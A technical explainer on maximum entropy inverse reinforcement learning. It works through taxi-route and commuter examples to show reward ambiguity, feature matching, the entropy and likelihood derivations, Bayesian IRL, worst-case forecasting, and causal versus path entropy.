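# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the diversity of inferred behaviours

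## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why the data leave it open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the reverse problem of finding behaviour that collects a large total of a given reward. Maximum entropy IRL is a family of IRL methods that choose the model of behaviour with the most random actions, among those that reproduce chosen averages of the data, and derive the reward from that model. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the approach to model how 25 taxi drivers found their way around Pittsburgh.

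### Drivers, roads and rewards

The usual model of the driver's world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next (the dynamics). In the Pittsburgh model, a state is a road segment and an action is a move onto an adjoining segment, which gives over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. The dynamics are trivial there because a driver who turns left ends up in the street on the left, whereas a robot turning left on ice might slip and end up somewhere else.

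A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, or path, is one complete sequence of states and actions, here a trip from origin to destination. A trajectory used as data is called a demonstration, and whoever produced it is the demonstrator.

Nobody can fit a separate reward for 300,000 road segments from a few thousand trips, so most methods build the reward from features, meaning measured properties of states or actions. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 of them, mostly miles on each kind of road and numbers of each kind of turn. With features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$, a linear reward is

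$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s) = w\cdot\phi(s).$$

The weights work as exchange rates. If each minute has a weight of −1 and each turn −3, the driver will accept up to three extra minutes to avoid a turn. A preference for something nobody measured, such as a view of the river, has no weight of its own and can only distort the other weights.

Suppose a commuter has four ways to work, and the only features are minutes and turns.

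| Route | Minutes | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | 2 |
| High street | 18 | 4 |
| Back streets | 16 | 6 |
| River detour | 25 | 3 |

Inferring a reward can help where simply copying the commuter's actions would fail. A copy has nothing to go on in situations the data don't cover. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, included a baseline that repeated the expert's action in any state the expert had visited and acted at random everywhere else. A copy also doesn't adapt when conditions change. If roadworks add five minutes to the motorway, a copy of a motorway driver stays on the motorway, whereas someone who knows how the driver trades minutes against turns can work out the new best route. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a slight change in the dynamics is likely to make a learned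 policy unusable, while the reward still applies. Inference also avoids the need to write a reward by hand, since for many tasks people can demonstrate what they want but can't write it down. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could specify a reward for "driving well".

Inferring a reward from behaviour works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million Google Maps trips, whose recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But predicting how drivers will respond to changes in the road network is harder than recommending good routes on the existing one. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a reward that reproduces current behaviour may not credibly predict the effects of a toll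 or a closure, and they find little evidence so far from actual interventions.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the commuter takes the motorway every morning. Let each minute carry a penalty of 1 and each turn a penalty of $t$. The total penalty is then $20 + 2t$ for the motorway, $18 + 4t$ for the high street and $16 + 6t$ for the back streets, so the motorway is at least as good as either whenever $t$ is 1 or more (and it beats the river detour at any positive $t$). The commuter's choice is therefore consistent with a turn being as bad as one minute, ten or sixty, and observing a thousand more mornings on the motorway would not narrow this down.

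Both rewards fit the old data perfectly, but they imply different routes once roadworks lengthen the motorway drive to 25 minutes. If each turn counts as two minutes, the high street totals 26 minutes against the motorway's 29, so the commuter should switch. If each turn counts as ten minutes, the motorway is still better, at 45 against 58.

There is a worse candidate. Give every minute and every turn a weight of zero, and all four routes have the same total, so no route beats any other and every policy is optimal, including the one in the data. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this problem degeneracy and characterised the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Label the observed action in every state $a_1$. The condition, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces it, is that for every other action $a$

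$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0.$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below one that multiplies reward once for each further step into the future. The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from each state onwards. So the inequality requires that, from every state, the observed action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

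This condition is linear in the reward $R$, so zero satisfies it, as do any positive multiple of a solution and the sum of any two solutions. Excluding the zero reward helps little, because a sensible solution divided by a million is still a solution.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays undetermined even under perfect information about optimal behaviour. By Rawat and Rust's count, if the reward has a free number for each action in each state, complete knowledge of the policy leaves one number per state open. Part of this freedom is potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves behaviour in the original environment exactly as it was. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem. Economists often remove the remaining freedom by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action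 in every state. If they assume wrongly, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, but its predictions about new circumstances can fail. A reward linear in two features has far fewer free numbers, which helps, but the commuter example shows that the data can still leave the reward undetermined.

The zero reward gets more attention than it deserves. It fits any behaviour only because the test is whether the behaviour is optimal, and under a zero reward all behaviours tie for optimal. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that the example is misleading, because under a maximum entropy model of behaviour a constant reward no longer explains whatever the demonstrator did.

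### Preferring the reward with the widest margin

Ng and Russell addressed this ambiguity by choosing, from all the reward functions that fit, the one that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. They maximised the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, and capped the size of the reward so that the gap could not grow without limit. They also added a penalty that pushes the reward to zero in most states. The result is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly.

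The widest margin is a convention, and the commuter's routes show how arbitrary it can be. If we apply it to whole routes and limit each weight to between −1 and 1, the weights that put the motorway furthest ahead of its closest rival are −1 per turn and −1/7 per minute, so a turn is as bad as seven minutes. If we then remove the river detour, which the commuter never took, the best weights become −1 per turn and +1 per minute. These weights describe someone who prefers longer journeys, even though the commuter's behaviour has not changed.

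The approach has a more serious problem when demonstrations are imperfect. Suppose that over ten mornings the commuter takes the motorway five times, the back streets four times and, once, half asleep, the river detour. The back streets save four minutes but add four turns, so they and the motorway can both be optimal only if a minute and a turn carry the same weight, $c$. Both routes then total $22c$ and the detour totals $28c$, so all three can be optimal only if $c$ is zero. The only reward that makes all ten trips optimal therefore gives no weight to minutes or turns, which makes it useless for distinguishing between routes.

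Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich developed a more robust maximum-margin method in 2006, which scores the disagreement between demonstrator and model and minimises a relaxed version of it. This method will return a reward for the sleepy commuter, but Ziebart and colleagues saw significant drawbacks whenever no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, and they thought this happened quite often. Drivers make mistakes, and they also respond to things missing from the map, like a blocked lane or a passenger's request, which can make a sensible choice look like a mistake. The margin method can also predict a route but assigns no probabilities to routes, so it cannot represent variety such as the commuter taking the motorway on half of all mornings.

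### Matching averages instead

Abbeel and Ng changed the question. They wanted a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator, and saw that this doesn't require the right reward. Define the feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ as the average total of each feature along a trajectory, discounted by $\gamma$ at each step, and write $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's. Then for any weights $w$ of length at most one, and any policy whose feature expectations lie within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's,

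$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi),$$

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The first line holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The second line means that close averages give close returns. If the demonstrator's trips average 18 minutes and 4 turns, then any policy with those averages has an average cost of $18 + 4t$, the same as the demonstrator's, whatever $t$ is.

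This guarantee is strong but limited. It covers rewards that are linear in the chosen features; if the true reward has other components, Abbeel and Ng show that the loss grows at most in proportion to their size. It ensures only that the model performs about as well as the demonstrator, so a bad driver yields an equally bad model. It applies only to the road network on which the averages match, and not to the same city after a road closure. It also assumes good estimates of the averages. Abbeel and Ng show that $2k/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2 \cdot \log(2k/\delta)$ demonstrations are enough. For $k = 22$ features scaled between 0 and 1, a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, an error $\varepsilon$ of a tenth of the largest possible return and a 5 per cent chance of failure $\delta$, that is about 30,000 trips. The Pittsburgh data held about 13,000, but such bounds are usually pessimistic, and fewer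 trips may well be enough.

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between two steps. They choose the weights that best separate the demonstrator's averages from those of every policy found so far, then compute the optimal policy for those weights and add it to the collection. When no weights separate the demonstrator's averages from those of the collected policies by more than $\varepsilon$, they mix the policies by picking one at random, with set probabilities, before setting out and following it for the whole trip.

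Suppose this search is run on a commuter who takes the high street every day, averaging 18 minutes and 4 turns, and that it starts from the river detour. The weights that best separate the data from the detour are in the proportion −7 per minute to +1 per turn, and the back streets are optimal under them. Separating the data from the detour, the back streets and every mixture of the two then requires weights in the proportion −1 per minute to −3 per turn, under which the motorway is optimal. An equal mixture of the motorway and the back streets averages exactly 18 minutes and 4 turns, so the search stops. That mixture matches the commuter's averages using two routes the commuter never drove, and it never includes the high street.

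The high street's total is always halfway between the totals of the other two routes, so it can tie for best but never win outright. Any mix of the three routes that uses the motorway and the back streets equally often has the same averages. The averages therefore can't distinguish a commuter who always takes the high street from one who flips a coin between the other two. Ziebart and colleagues' main complaint against feature matching was that many policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng offered no way to choose among them. The complaint has little force for Abbeel and Ng's purpose, because all the matching policies earn the same return, but it is decisive for anyone who wants to predict which street a driver will take or how varied a population of drivers is.

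### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

What feature matching lacks is a rule for choosing one probability distribution from the many that fit. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, supplies the usual one. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. A fair coin has entropy $-2 \times 0.5\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$, and a coin with two heads has zero. For a fixed number of outcomes, entropy is largest when all are equally likely.

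In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that, when information is incomplete, one should choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with the information. Any other choice favours some outcomes over others without support from that information.

Suppose you know only that a die averages 4.5 over many throws, where a fair die would average 3.5. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, would fit, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. But choosing that distribution means assuming that the other four faces never come up, which the average doesn't justify. The maximum entropy distribution gives every face some probability, rising from about 5 per cent for a one to 35 per cent for a six, and has an entropy of 1.61 nats. It is spread out because you know only the average. If the die really does show only fours and fives, the maximum entropy distribution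 is wrong, and someone who records only the average will never discover the error, however many more throws they make.

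## How maximising entropy selects one reward

Maximum entropy IRL applies Jaynes's rule to trips instead of dice. The outcomes are whole trajectories, the information is the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the rule chooses the most spread-out distribution over trajectories that has those averages. In a deterministic world such as a road network, each action has only one possible result, so all the spread comes from the driver's choices. (Where outcomes are uncertain, the entropy of trajectories also counts luck, and causal entropy, which counts only the choices, takes its place.)

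### Three routes and one average

Suppose a driver has three routes to work, which take 3, 4 and 5 minutes, and travel time is the only feature. Over ten mornings the driver takes the fastest route six times, the middle one three times and the slowest once. The average travel time is 3.5 minutes.

Let $q$ be the probability of the slowest route. For the average to be 3.5, the middle route must have probability $0.5 - 2q$ and the fastest $0.5 + q$. Every distribution that matches the data therefore corresponds to one value of $q$ between 0 and 0.25.

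| $q$ | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.898 |
| 0.116 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.901 |
| 0.250 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.562 |

The driver in the first row never takes the slowest route, and the driver in the last row never takes the middle route. Both average 3.5 minutes. The second row is the recorded split, and the third has the highest entropy of all.

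To find that maximum by hand, set the slope of the entropy with respect to $q$ to zero:

$$-\ln(0.5+q) + 2\ln(0.5-2q) - \ln q = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad (0.5-2q)^2 = q\,(0.5+q).$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.116$. The condition means that the middle route's probability, squared, equals the product of the other two, so each extra minute multiplies the probability by the same factor, here about 0.434. (In the die example, each extra pip multiplies it by about 1.45.) The reward per minute is the natural logarithm of 0.434, which is about −0.834.

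The model's probabilities happen to be close to the recorded split. But a driver who took the fastest route on 75 per cent of mornings and the slowest on the rest would have produced the same model, because the fit uses only the average from the data.

### The multipliers are the reward weights

A real road network has far too many paths for a table, but the same calculus works. Write $\phi(\tau)$ for the feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$, and $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's averages. The problem is

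$$\max_p\; -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\ln p(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) = \mu_E,\quad \sum_\tau p(\tau) = 1.$$

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrange multiplier, which turns a constraint into a charge for violating it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) sets out the version needed here, with one multiplier for each feature, collected in a vector $w$, and another, $\eta$, to make the probabilities sum to one:

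$$\Lambda = -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\ln p(\tau) + w\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)\phi(\tau) - \mu_E\Big) + \eta\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

At the maximum, a tiny change in any one probability leaves $\Lambda$ the same, so its derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ is zero:

$$-\ln p(\tau) - 1 + w\cdot\phi(\tau) + \eta = 0.$$

Solving for $p(\tau)$ gives $e^{\eta-1}e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}$. The first factor is the same for every trajectory and only scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Hence

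$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau')}.$$

Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so no other distribution does as well.

The exponent $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ is a linear reward summed along the trajectory, and the multipliers are its weights. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that the constraint makes the reward linear in the features. For example, a fit that matches average minutes yields a reward per minute.

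One extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely, and paths with equal rewards are equally likely. Some other models lack the second property. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three routes with equal reward from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The path model gives each route probability one third. A model that randomises at each junction, according to the value of the best route onwards, gives the separate route probability one half and the other two a quarter each.

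The exponent can be called a reward because a driver who earned it, plus a bonus of one unit for each nat of entropy, would choose exactly these probabilities. At a reward of −0.834 per minute, always taking the fastest route scores −2.50, an even split over the three routes scores −2.24, and the fitted distribution scores −2.02, which is the best possible. A policy that maximises reward plus entropy is called soft-optimal. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the bonus lets the model treat a demonstrator's poorer choices as random mistakes.

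Economists reached the same formula by assuming that people always take the best option, but that each option has random advantages on the day which the analyst can't see. Rawat and Rust call the causal-entropy version "nearly isomorphic" to these economic models. Both accounts imply the same choice probabilities, so we can't tell from records of choices whether drivers enjoy being random or are responding to hidden advantages.

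The derivation also removes some of the ambiguity in earlier methods. Those methods tested whether the demonstrated behaviour was optimal, so any positive multiple of a good reward was just as good. Here, doubling the weight to −1.668 changes the probabilities to about 82, 15 and 3 per cent and lowers the average to 3.21 minutes, which no longer matches the demonstrations. However, the scale is fixed only relative to the entropy bonus. If we assumed a bonus of two units per nat (a higher temperature), every weight would double.

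Maximising entropy selects one reward only up to differences that the data can't resolve. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward doesn't change the trajectories' probabilities, and if every minute of driving uses the same amount of petrol, the data determine only the combined weight of minutes and petrol. In an early summary of the method, Ziebart and colleagues acknowledged that the demonstrator's exact reward might not be recoverable. They instead promised Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the learned behaviour would perform as well as the demonstrator's.

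### Entropy selects the behaviour

The method is often summarised as picking the reward whose policy has the most entropy, which is wrong if taken literally. Gleave and Toyer use almost these words for the causal-entropy version. If we search all rewards for the one with the most random soft-optimal policy, we get a weight of zero. That policy takes each route with probability one third and has an entropy of 1.099 nats, but it averages 4 minutes, not 3.5. If we consider only rewards whose soft-optimal policy averages 3.5 minutes, the only possible weight is −0.834, so maximising entropy has no effect on the choice. The summary also fails if "policy" means "optimal policy", because any negative weight makes the fastest route optimal every morning, any positive weight makes the slowest route optimal, and only a weight of zero allows an average of 3.5.

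Maximising entropy selects the reward indirectly. It selects one behaviour from all the distributions that match the averages, and the Lagrange multipliers on those matching constraints then determine the reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) follows this order. It first chooses the policy with the highest entropy, and the reward is then "recovered implicitly through the feature-matching constraint".

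"Price" has its economic meaning here, which is how much the objective could improve if the constraint were slightly looser. If the required average rises from 3.5 minutes to 3.51, the highest attainable entropy rises by 0.0082 nats, or 0.82 nats per minute. This rate approaches 0.834 as the step shrinks. At an average of 4 minutes, an even split already satisfies the constraint, so the constraint does not reduce the entropy and the weight is zero. Above 4 minutes the weight is positive. As the average falls towards 3, the price rises without limit, so no finite weight fits a driver who always takes the fastest route.

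This property is slightly awkward, since the older methods handle a perfectly consistent driver most easily. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, state that it is ruled out when some behaviour achieves the averages and the fitted distribution gives every possible choice some probability. They add that letting the averages deviate slightly fixes the remaining cases.

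The commuter who always takes the high street, averaging 18 minutes and 4 turns, is one of those cases. Minutes and turns add up to 22 on every route except the river detour, where they add up to 28. The commuter's average total is 22, so the detour must have probability zero. The distribution with the highest entropy gives each of the other three routes a probability of one third. Finite weights can only approach this distribution, as the penalties on minutes and turns grow together. Maximising entropy gives the single answer that feature matching lacked, but that answer is wrong both for this commuter and for the one who flips a coin between the motorway and the back streets.

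### The same weights maximise the likelihood

There is a second way to arrive at the same weights, which doesn't mention entropy at all. Assume that trajectories follow the exponential formula, and ask which weights make the recorded trips most probable. For $n$ trips the log-likelihood is

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^n \ln p(\tau_i) = n\,\big(w\cdot\mu_E - \ln Z(w)\big).$$

Differentiating $\ln Z(w)$ gives $\sum_\tau p(\tau)\phi(\tau)$, the model's own average features, which we can write as $\mathbb{E}_w[\phi]$. The gradient is therefore

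$$\nabla L(w) = n\,\big(\mu_E - \mathbb{E}_w[\phi]\big),$$

observed features minus expected features. At the maximum it is zero, so the model's averages equal the data's, which is the constraint that the entropy problem started from.

The gradient also shows which way to adjust a wrong weight. With a weight of zero, the model predicts an average of 4 minutes, but the average in the data is 3.5. The difference is −0.5 per trip, so the weight should fall. At −1, the model predicts 3.42 minutes and the difference is +0.08, so the weight has fallen too far. The two averages agree at a weight of −0.834.

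This search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one, because the log-likelihood is concave, as *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. Its curvature is minus $n$ times the variance of the features under the model, so it is never positive. (Ziebart and colleagues call the log-likelihood convex, which is true of the negative log-likelihood.)

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that maximum likelihood and a min-max form of entropy-regularised IRL coincide on any data set when dynamics are deterministic. When outcomes involve chance, they still coincide for the full population of trips but can differ on a finite sample, and the likelihood problem is generally no longer convex.

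Likelihood also helps when the demonstrator's averages are uncertain. The entropy problem treats them as known, but ten trips give only an estimate. Ziebart and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Dudík and Schapire that allowing each average to be off by some tolerance is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the likelihood. The penalty is proportional to the size of each weight, and the tolerance sets its strength. If we allow an error of 0.1 minutes, the model can settle at an average of 3.6, where entropy is higher, and the weight shrinks from −0.834 to −0.640. With the same tolerance, the driver who always takes the fastest route gets a weight of −2.38 instead of minus infinity. That weight depends on the tolerance as much as on the driver, and anyone reporting it should say so.

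### One reward, many trajectories

Maximum entropy IRL produces a probability distribution over trajectories and a single value for the reward weights $w$, but some texts say that it produces a distribution over reward functions. Arora and Doshi introduce entropy methods this way, as do Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, though both then give the right equations. Osa and colleagues use nearly the same sentence as the textbook, but correctly write "behaviors" instead of "reward functions". *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also correctly says that the principle selects a distribution over trajectories.

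The method that does yield a distribution over rewards is Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007. It starts from a prior, meaning a probability for each candidate reward before seeing any data, and updates it on the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R).$$

The result is called the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir base the likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ on the value of each action, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. This likelihood differs from the path model in a network, but the two are the same for a single choice between three routes, which makes them easy to compare.

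If every weight per minute has the same prior probability, 95 per cent of the posterior after the ten trips lies between about −1.9 and −0.04. The driver almost certainly dislikes extra minutes, but how strongly is very unclear. After a thousand trips in the same proportions, the range narrows to between −0.92 and −0.74. In both cases, the maximum entropy model gives the three routes probabilities of 62, 27 and 12 per cent. This spread across routes describes how the driver's choice varies from one morning to the next, and more data won't reduce it. More data does reduce the spread of the posterior, which describes our uncertainty about the reward.

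The randomness of a fitted policy therefore doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward. A policy fitted to ten trips can be sharply peaked even though its reward weights are poorly estimated, while a million trips can determine the weights of a very random driver almost exactly.

The two methods are still closely related. With a flat prior, the peak of the posterior is the maximum entropy reward, and a Laplace prior, which favours weights near zero, gives the penalised version. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir found that Ng and Russell's margin method also corresponds to the peak of a posterior under a Laplace prior. However, as Rawat and Rust describe it, Bayesian IRL treats a random choice as an error in optimising, whereas in maximum entropy IRL randomising is optimal, given the bonus.

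Researchers prefer to infer a single reward in large part because it takes less computation. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL was hard to scale and had worked only in relatively simple environments, while methods related to maximum entropy IRL had been used to learn to control simulated robots. For a small linear model, however, a rough measure of uncertainty takes little computation, because the curvature of the log-likelihood gives a standard error. For the ten trips, the standard error is about 0.46, more than half the size of the weight.

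### Insurance against the worst case

The best justification for choosing the most random model, even though the driver may be much less random, treats the model as a forecast. Before each trip, a forecaster gives every route a probability. The forecaster's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the route the driver then takes. This loss is large if the forecaster thought that route very unlikely, and infinite if the forecaster gave it a probability of zero.

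Suppose the forecaster knows only that the driver averages 3.5 minutes. Grünwald and Dawid show in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004) that the maximum entropy distribution then has the smallest worst-case expected loss. They trace this result back at least to Topsøe in 1979.

The proof is short. Let $p^*$ be the maximum entropy distribution. Its expected loss, against any driver with the right averages, is

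$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln p^*(\tau)] = \ln Z(w) - w\cdot\mathbb{E}[\phi(\tau)] = \ln Z(w) - w\cdot\mu_E = H(p^*).$$

The loss of $p^*$ depends on the driver only through the averages, which are fixed, so it is 0.901 for every driver with those averages. Any other forecast has a worst-case loss above 0.901, because the driver might behave exactly as $p^*$ describes, and $p^*$ is the best forecast for that driver.

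These are the expected losses for three forecasts and three drivers, all averaging 3.5 minutes. Each split lists the percentages for the 3-, 4- and 5-minute routes.

| Forecast | Driver 50/50/0 | Driver 60/30/10 | Driver 75/0/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| 60/30/10 | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.959 |
| 50/50/0 | 0.693 | infinite | infinite |

Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, cites this protection as the reason to leave behaviour as uncertain as the constraints allow. His 2010 paper with Bagnell and Dey extends the theorem to settings with random outcomes, where the forecaster predicts each action from what has happened so far.

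This protection against the worst case is attractive, but it only caps the loss, which can be higher than necessary for a particular driver. Someone who knew that the driver never takes the slowest route could cut the loss from 0.901 to 0.693. The cap also holds only if the average is right. Ten trips leave a standard error of about 0.2 minutes, and if the driver's long-run average is 3.7 minutes, the expected loss is 1.07.

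The choice of log loss also matters. Log loss suits data compression, where it corresponds to message length, and certain kinds of gambling. A dispatcher who cares about how many minutes the forecast is off has a different loss. Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss function has its own version of entropy, which can select a different distribution.

The theorem's biggest limitation for IRL is that it concerns trajectories, not rewards. It supports 62, 27 and 12 per cent as a cautious forecast for these three routes. It gives no reason to think that the driver's actual reward is −0.834 per minute, or that the forecast will hold once the council closes a road.

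### The clash with Bayesian updating

The most serious philosophical objection to the entropy principle is that it conflicts with Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. Seidenfeld raised it in 1986 and Uffink in 1996.

Three routes are enough to show the conflict. Under the entropy principle, someone who knows nothing about the driver's average gives each route a probability of one third. Suppose they expect to learn the average tomorrow. Whatever it turns out to be, their new probability for the four-minute route will be at most one third, and exactly one third only if the average is 4 minutes. At 3.5 minutes, for example, it will be 0.268. But a Bayesian's probability today must equal the expected value of their probability tomorrow. So today's one third makes sense only for someone already certain that the average will be 4 minutes, and this person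 knows nothing about the average.

The usual reply is that the maximum entropy distribution is a decision, not necessarily a belief. A forecaster who wants protection against the worst driver can choose a probability of one third today and 0.268 tomorrow, because learning the average changes the worst case. On this view, the minimax theorem justifies the maximum entropy principle without any claim about what a rational person should believe.

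Grünwald and Dawid are more cautious about this than some who cite them. They neither endorse nor reject the maximum entropy principle, warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems, and concede that the conflict with updating also affects their generalised entropies. They quote a referee's complaint that they had only spread the problem "to a new level of abstraction and generality".

The reply seems good enough for someone who needs a cautious model of behaviour and accepts log loss. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know what the driver values, because a hedge against the worst case is not evidence about the driver's motives. That person is better off with the likelihood argument, which derives the same weights from an assumption about how drivers choose. The assumption may be false, but it can be tested. If each extra minute multiplies a route's probability by the same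 factor, a departure from that pattern as large as the one in the 6/3/1 split would be unremarkable in ten trips, but would occur in only about one in a hundred samples of a thousand trips.

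## Which entropy to maximise when outcomes are uncertain

When actions have uncertain results, as they do for the robot on ice, a recorded trajectory depends on both choices and chance. Anyone fitting a model has to decide whether the entropy should include both.

### Choice and luck in one number

From a given starting state, the probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities:

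$$p(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Taking minus the logarithm and averaging turns the product into a sum, as Gleave and Toyer show:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\ln p(\tau)]}_{\text{path entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]}_{\text{causal entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \ln P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{transition entropy}}.$$

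Causal entropy is the expected sum of the entropies of the action choices, each conditioned only on what has happened so far. Transition entropy measures the randomness in how the world responds to those actions. A policy can raise transition entropy by favouring states and actions with uncertain outcomes, even though it can't change the odds of each outcome once the state and action are given.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a safe route and a shortcut. The safe route always leads to a good state through an intermediate state. The shortcut leads directly to either the good state or a bad one, with equal probability. If the agent takes each option half the time, its causal entropy is 0.693 nats and its path entropy is 1.040. If it takes the shortcut two times in three, causal entropy falls to 0.637, but path entropy rises to its maximum of 1.099. So if we know nothing about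 the agent's preferences and maximise path entropy, we predict that it will usually take the shortcut.

Each fair coin toss along a route has the same effect as adding 0.693 units of reward, so ten tosses make a route about a thousand times as likely as one with no tosses and the same expected reward. Osa and colleagues call this effect "bonus entropy", and maximising causal entropy removes it.

### The risky shortcut

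In this example, which Gleave and Toyer simplified from one in Ziebart's thesis, the good state is worth 1, the bad state −100 and everything else 0, without discounting. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, so hardly anyone should take it.

The exponential formula of the last section ignores the odds, and would make the lucky shortcut exactly as likely as the safe route. The path-entropy version therefore multiplies in the transition probabilities when outcomes are uncertain:

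$$p(\tau) \propto e^{R(\tau)}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

| Trajectory | Chance | Reward | Chance × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 2/3 |
| Shortcut, lucky | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 1/3 |
| Shortcut, unlucky | 0.5 | −100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

According to this formula, the agent gambles a third of the time and almost never loses, even though the coin is fair. Increasing the penalty, even to a million, would leave the probability of gambling at one third. If the safe route's extra length reduced its reward by one unit, the agent would gamble 58 per cent of the time.

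The causal-entropy version averages over the coin before comparing the actions. The safe route is worth 1 and the shortcut $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -49.5$, so

$$P(\text{shortcut}) = \frac{e^{-49.5}}{e^{1}+e^{-49.5}} \approx e^{-50.5} \approx 1.2\times 10^{-22}.$$

Bonus entropy accounts for almost none of the gap. An agent that maximised reward plus path entropy, and had to accept the result of a fair coin toss, would gain only $\ln 2$ from the shortcut, which doubles the probability to about $2.3 \times 10^{-22}$. The probability jumps to one third because the formula treats the outcome as a choice, like the action, although no real policy can win every toss. Gleave and Toyer describe this as a "log cost", here $\ln 2$, that the agent incurs for the outcome it would like. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) makes the general point that the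 best distribution over paths may not split into a policy and the dynamics.

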